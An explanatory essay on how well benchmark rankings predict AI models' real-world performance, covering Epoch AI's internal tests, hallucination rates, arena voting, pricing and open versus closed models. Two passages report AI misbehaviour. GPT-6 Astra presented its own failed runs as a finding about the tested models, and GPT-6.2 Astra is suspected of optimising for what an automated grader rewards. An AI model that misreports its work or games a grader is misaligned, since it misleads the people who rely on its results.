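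Evaluators often save money by leaving many combinations of model and tooling untested. Shi and colleagues tested 15 of their 35. Statistical models can estimate the missing results, but Bulut found in simulations that the estimates were off by about 5 percentage points when the effect of tooling varied little between models, and by 14 to 15 when it varied a lot.

The comparison should also hold total cost equal. On Vercel's benchmark, a scan cost $56 with Sol and $12 with Kimi K3, so the same money buys four or five scans with Kimi K3. Kimi K3 would have to double its score to match Sol. A second scan rarely raises the score by even 50%, and later scans usually add less, so repeated scans alone probably wouldn't close the gap. The total should include the cost of people's time checking reports, which could easily exceed the price of the scans.

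Such a test is affordable. Running four models in four scaffolds, with five runs of each combination, would take 80 scans. At the $108 that Galea Curmi and Wilde paid for a run with GPT-5.5, the scans would cost less than $9,000, though Mythos would cost more. Confirming the findings would account for most of the expense. The code would have to contain flaws that no model could have read about, and each scaffold's designers would need to put similar effort into adapting it to every model.

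A separate grid for exploit construction would reveal more, because the models differ most there. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview gained full control of the target on 16 to 18 of 41 flaws and GPT-5.5 on one or two, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* Specialised tooling might raise GPT-5.5's score a lot, but the main experiments on tooling so far don't test this. The models Fort tested only described exploits, and Galea Curmi and Wilde instructed theirs to read the code without attacking it.

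## Do benchmark rankings predict performance in real work?

Buyers often start choosing a model by looking at its rank on a general index. Epoch AI has checked how well such a rank predicts performance on its own employees' work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (November 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 met 82% of Epoch AI's requirements and Astra met 65%.

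### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

The first round, in October, had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Mantell and Stewart report in the October edition of *The Epoch Brief* that each of the six models got its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would. Each model had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

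In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Epoch AI graded AI models' work against the requirements it would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean it could safely hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each, but Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

A model that scores 65% may save less than 65% of the labour, because the requirements it met may be the easier ones and someone still has to find its mistakes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the tested models. Fixing that report would require rerunning the experiment, not just correcting a few sentences.

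None of the six models in Hong's November round met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models analysed a data centre at the level Epoch AI expects of a contractor. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason to be cautious about using models as graders.

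| Model | Round | Epoch Capabilities Index | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 169 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October | 166 | 65% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | about 174 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 174 | 82% |

In October, models three points apart on the index did equally well at the work, but in November, models tied on the index were 17 points apart at the work. Comparisons between the rounds are less reliable because Epoch AI changed the statistical method behind its index on 4 November and drops tasks that models have mastered. It had already removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.

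The 17-point difference is also uncertain, because the result of a study this small depends heavily on which tasks it includes. With 11 tasks, as in the October round, if the difference between two models had a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks, the 95% margin of error on the average difference would be about 13 points, and a 17-point lead would be clear. With a standard deviation of 30 points, the margin would be about 20 points, and the lead could be due to chance. Adding tasks would reduce the uncertainty more than giving each model several attempts at each task.

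GDPx, another November test, ranked the same two models in the opposite order. This SemiAnalysis benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology, law and quantitative trading. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but was weak at software engineering. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that Astra was substantially ahead of Fable 5.2, mostly because of science-heavy fields.

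| Evaluation | Fable 5.2 against GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Roughly level |
| Epoch AI's own work | Fable 5.2 ahead by 17 points |
| GDPx | GPT-6.2 Astra substantially ahead |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Fable 5.2 at maximum reasoning effort | Fable 5.2 ahead, 65 to 62 |
| The same index, Fable 5.2 one setting lower | Level at 62 |

These results don't necessarily conflict, because designing a chart for Epoch AI has little in common with designing a chip. Even within Epoch AI's index, the models' ranking depends on the field. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind on software engineering.

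The developer's description helps little in choosing between them. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises "professional outputs that match industry standards". The model did not meet Epoch AI's standard, though the claim may hold for some industries and tasks.

### How often a model guesses

Two models with the same share of correct answers can differ greatly in how often they answer the remaining questions wrongly instead of admitting that they do not know. Artificial Analysis tests this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that a model may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. In autumn 2026 the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

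The rate leaves out how much a model knows, so it does not give the number of wrong answers by itself. Here are three invented models with 100 questions each:

| Correct answers | Guessing rate | Wrong answers | Admissions of ignorance | Share of its answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 59% | 30 | 20 | 37% |
| 50 | 4% | 2 | 48 | 4% |
| 80 | 59% | 12 | 8 | 13% |

A benchmark that counts only correct answers would rank the first two models equally, even though a reader could trust almost everything the second one asserts and would have to check everything from the first. Whether the second or the third model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The third model leads by 68 points to 48 if each wrong answer cancels out one correct answer, but the second leads by 40 to 20 if each wrong answer cancels out five.

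The guesses are a problem for a lawyer checking citations but may not be for someone collecting ideas for an advertising campaign. But these rates come from tests of factual recall, and a model that guesses in such a test might look up the answer when it has a search tool. The models also ran at different effort settings, with GPT-6.2 Astra and Opus 5.5 at maximum and Gemini 4 Carbon at high.

### Votes from users

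In a public arena, a visitor types a request, sees replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The operator turns the votes into Elo-style ratings. The votes cover requests that no benchmark designer thought of, and they reflect qualities such as tone and clarity. But voters also favor confident or attractive answers that they cannot check, and their requests may be nothing like a company's work.

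Developers can also influence the ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, found that the operator of Chatbot Arena let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the results they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The paper also estimated that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. More data helps a developer tailor its models to the questions visitors ask and the answers they prefer.

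Choosing the best of many versions raises a rating even if the versions are equally good. Suppose 27 identical versions each get a rating with a standard error of 10 points. On average, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high. Under the usual Elo formula, a 20-point lead means winning only 53% of votes, but it can change the order at the top.

The arena's operator promised clearer rules after the Llama 4 release, in which the high-scoring version was specially tuned for conversation. The operator now also runs separate leaderboards for different kinds of work. Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra on the leaderboard for agents, according to Improvado's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*, but their margins of error overlapped. Specialised leaderboards give voters a narrower question to answer, but they do not by themselves stop selective publication.

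Users' opinions can still reveal problems that benchmarks miss. GPT-6.2 Astra has some of the highest scores of any model, yet Mowshowitz found that most of the feedback on it was negative. People complained that it could solve extremely hard problems but often failed to work out what they wanted. He suspects it is good at producing what an automated grader rewards. His sample includes only people who chose to comment, so it can't show how common the problem is, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had more to do to make its new models "nice to work with".

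### Paid usage and price

Customers who keep paying for a model have usually seen how well it does on their own tasks, so usage is evidence that no benchmark provides. But usage also reflects speed, habit, existing contracts, rules about where data may go, and which model comes bundled with other software.

Usage shares also depend heavily on the unit. Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million tokens of output. If customers spend $1 million on its output and $1 million on output from a model that costs $2 per million tokens, the two have equal shares of spending, but the cheaper model has produced 20 times as many tokens. Wordiness can also inflate a model's share of tokens. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 generated 275 million tokens on the tests in the Artificial Analysis index, almost four times the median. A customer who switched to it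 from a typical model could generate several times as many tokens while doing the same work.

Price is a poor guide to capability, since it also depends on running costs and competition. Anthropic charges much less for Fable 5.2 than it did for the weaker Fable 5.1. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn’t move* reports that Fable 5 scored highest in its test of business tasks and cost $4.24 per task, compared with $5.39 for GPT-5.5 and $7.22 for Claude Opus 4.7.

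Achieving a top score can also take too much time and money for ordinary use. Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task when it scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index. O’Shei thinks this suits overnight jobs, such as checking software or reading legal documents, but not work in which a person is waiting for a reply. A user who cannot wait that long will get a model with a lower score than the one in the ranking.

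### Are closed models more robust?

Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects that closed models tend to be more robust and generally useful than open-weight models with similar scores. He thinks Chinese open-weight labs pay slightly more attention to benchmarks, and that closed models have qualities that benchmarks do not capture well. If he is right, closed models should have the largest advantage for users who constantly bring new problems, such as office workers using a model as a personal assistant.

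Lambert offers no measurements for this claim, but several results fit it. Open-weight models trail closed models by more on private tests than on public ones, and Kimi K3 did worse in biology than expected from its coding scores. In Epoch AI's October round, open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks, where closed models did best. This last result is weak support because it would favour Lambert's claim only if the open-weight models had matched the closed ones on benchmarks.

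AISI found Kimi K3.1 Pro about as good as Claude Mythos 5 on cyber ranges that were new at the time, which suggests that Kimi is not good only at familiar tests. But comparing a single pair of models cannot settle the question either way, because two closed models can also differ widely. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, both closed, were level on Epoch AI's index but 17 points apart on its work. An open-weight model could therefore fall 17 points short of a closed model with the same index score for reasons unrelated to openness.

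A fair test would need many pairs of open-weight and closed models with similar index scores, all working on unfamiliar tasks in the same scaffolds. If Lambert is right, the closed model should win clearly more than half of the comparisons. Each side would also need models from several developers, or the result might only reflect one company's habits.

### When a gap at the top does not matter

Many users need a fixed level of ability. A shop that uses a model to sort customer emails doesn't benefit if the model can also prove theorems. If the frontier reaches the level the shop needs in January and an open-weight model reaches it in June, waiting for the open-weight model means a single five-month delay. After June, further progress at the frontier doesn't improve the sorting.

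Fable 5.1 reached such a level on Epoch AI's charting task. It made acceptable charts often enough for Epoch AI to automate part of that step in its daily work, so a better model would add little there. Mowshowitz (2026) also writes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that he does not find Fable 5.2 appreciably better than Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5.5 for everyday use. Lambert expects open-weight models to win a growing share of repetitive automated work.

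The testing company Signal65 calculated how many correctly completed office tasks $100 would buy:

| Model | Correct tasks per $100 | Cost per correct task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41 | $2.44 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74 | $1.35 |
| GLM-5.2 (on a rented server) | 191 | $0.52 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1,295 | $0.08 |

Fable 5.1 scored highest in all five job roles that Signal65 tested, but whether it is worth the money depends on how much a failure costs. At Signal65's rates, 100 attempts would cost about $220 with Fable 5.1 and $43 with GLM-5.2. If Fable 5.1 completed 90 of those tasks and GLM-5.2 completed 83, the buyer would pay about $176 more to avoid seven failures, or about $25 each. The extra spending makes sense if each failure would lose a customer, but not if an employee could correct it in two minutes.

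The argument has limits. Some users, such as trading firms or security teams facing attackers with the latest models, need an advantage over someone else, so the level they require rises with the frontier. Others take on harder work once a model can do it. Kan and colleagues agree that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks, but they expect AI's economic effects to concentrate in a few demanding fields. If so, the gap could influence much of AI's economic effect even if it is irrelevant to most tasks.

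A fixed level may also be harder to reach than an average score suggests, because it usually includes a limit on the error rate. Using a second model to check the first may not help much. Toloka found that when models from two laboratories failed the same task, they shared at least one identical error 71% of the time, compared with a baseline of 30%.

### What a ranking supports

A ranking is good evidence of large differences between models if they are run the same way and the work is like the tasks tested. The Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, shows how much the size of the difference matters. Human judges decide whether a model's work on each project is at least as good as the professional's. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us?* describes the index as more realistic than GDPval, another test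 of professional work, because its tasks come from real projects rather than being invented by experts.

In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects (38), Opus 4.8 on 8.3% (20) and GPT-5.5 on 6.3% (15). The five-project difference between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could easily be chance, while Fable 5's lead over both probably isn't. But the conditions weren't quite the same, because Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project and the others up to $50. The higher limit was meant to let most projects finish despite Fable 5's higher prices.

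Scores can be badly wrong and still put models in the right order. The Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge, which gave GPT-5.5 17.9% and Opus 4.8 18.8%, two to three times the scores from human judges. Its ranking still nearly matched the human one, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean an identical order). A buyer who relied on the automated judge would have picked the better models but greatly overestimated their performance.

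A buyer also cannot assume that a ranking carries over to different work. Models do worse on coding tasks that take humans longer, so METR can rank them by time horizon. On the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, success did not fall as human working time rose. A longer time horizon in software therefore gives little indication of which freelance projects a model could complete.

A buyer can use a ranking to draw up a shortlist and then run the candidates on a sample of real tasks. Even a small sample can reveal a large difference. If one model succeeds 90% of the time and another 50%, about 20 tasks for each model will give a statistically significant result roughly four times out of five. Detecting a difference between 80% and 65% equally reliably would take about 135 tasks for each.
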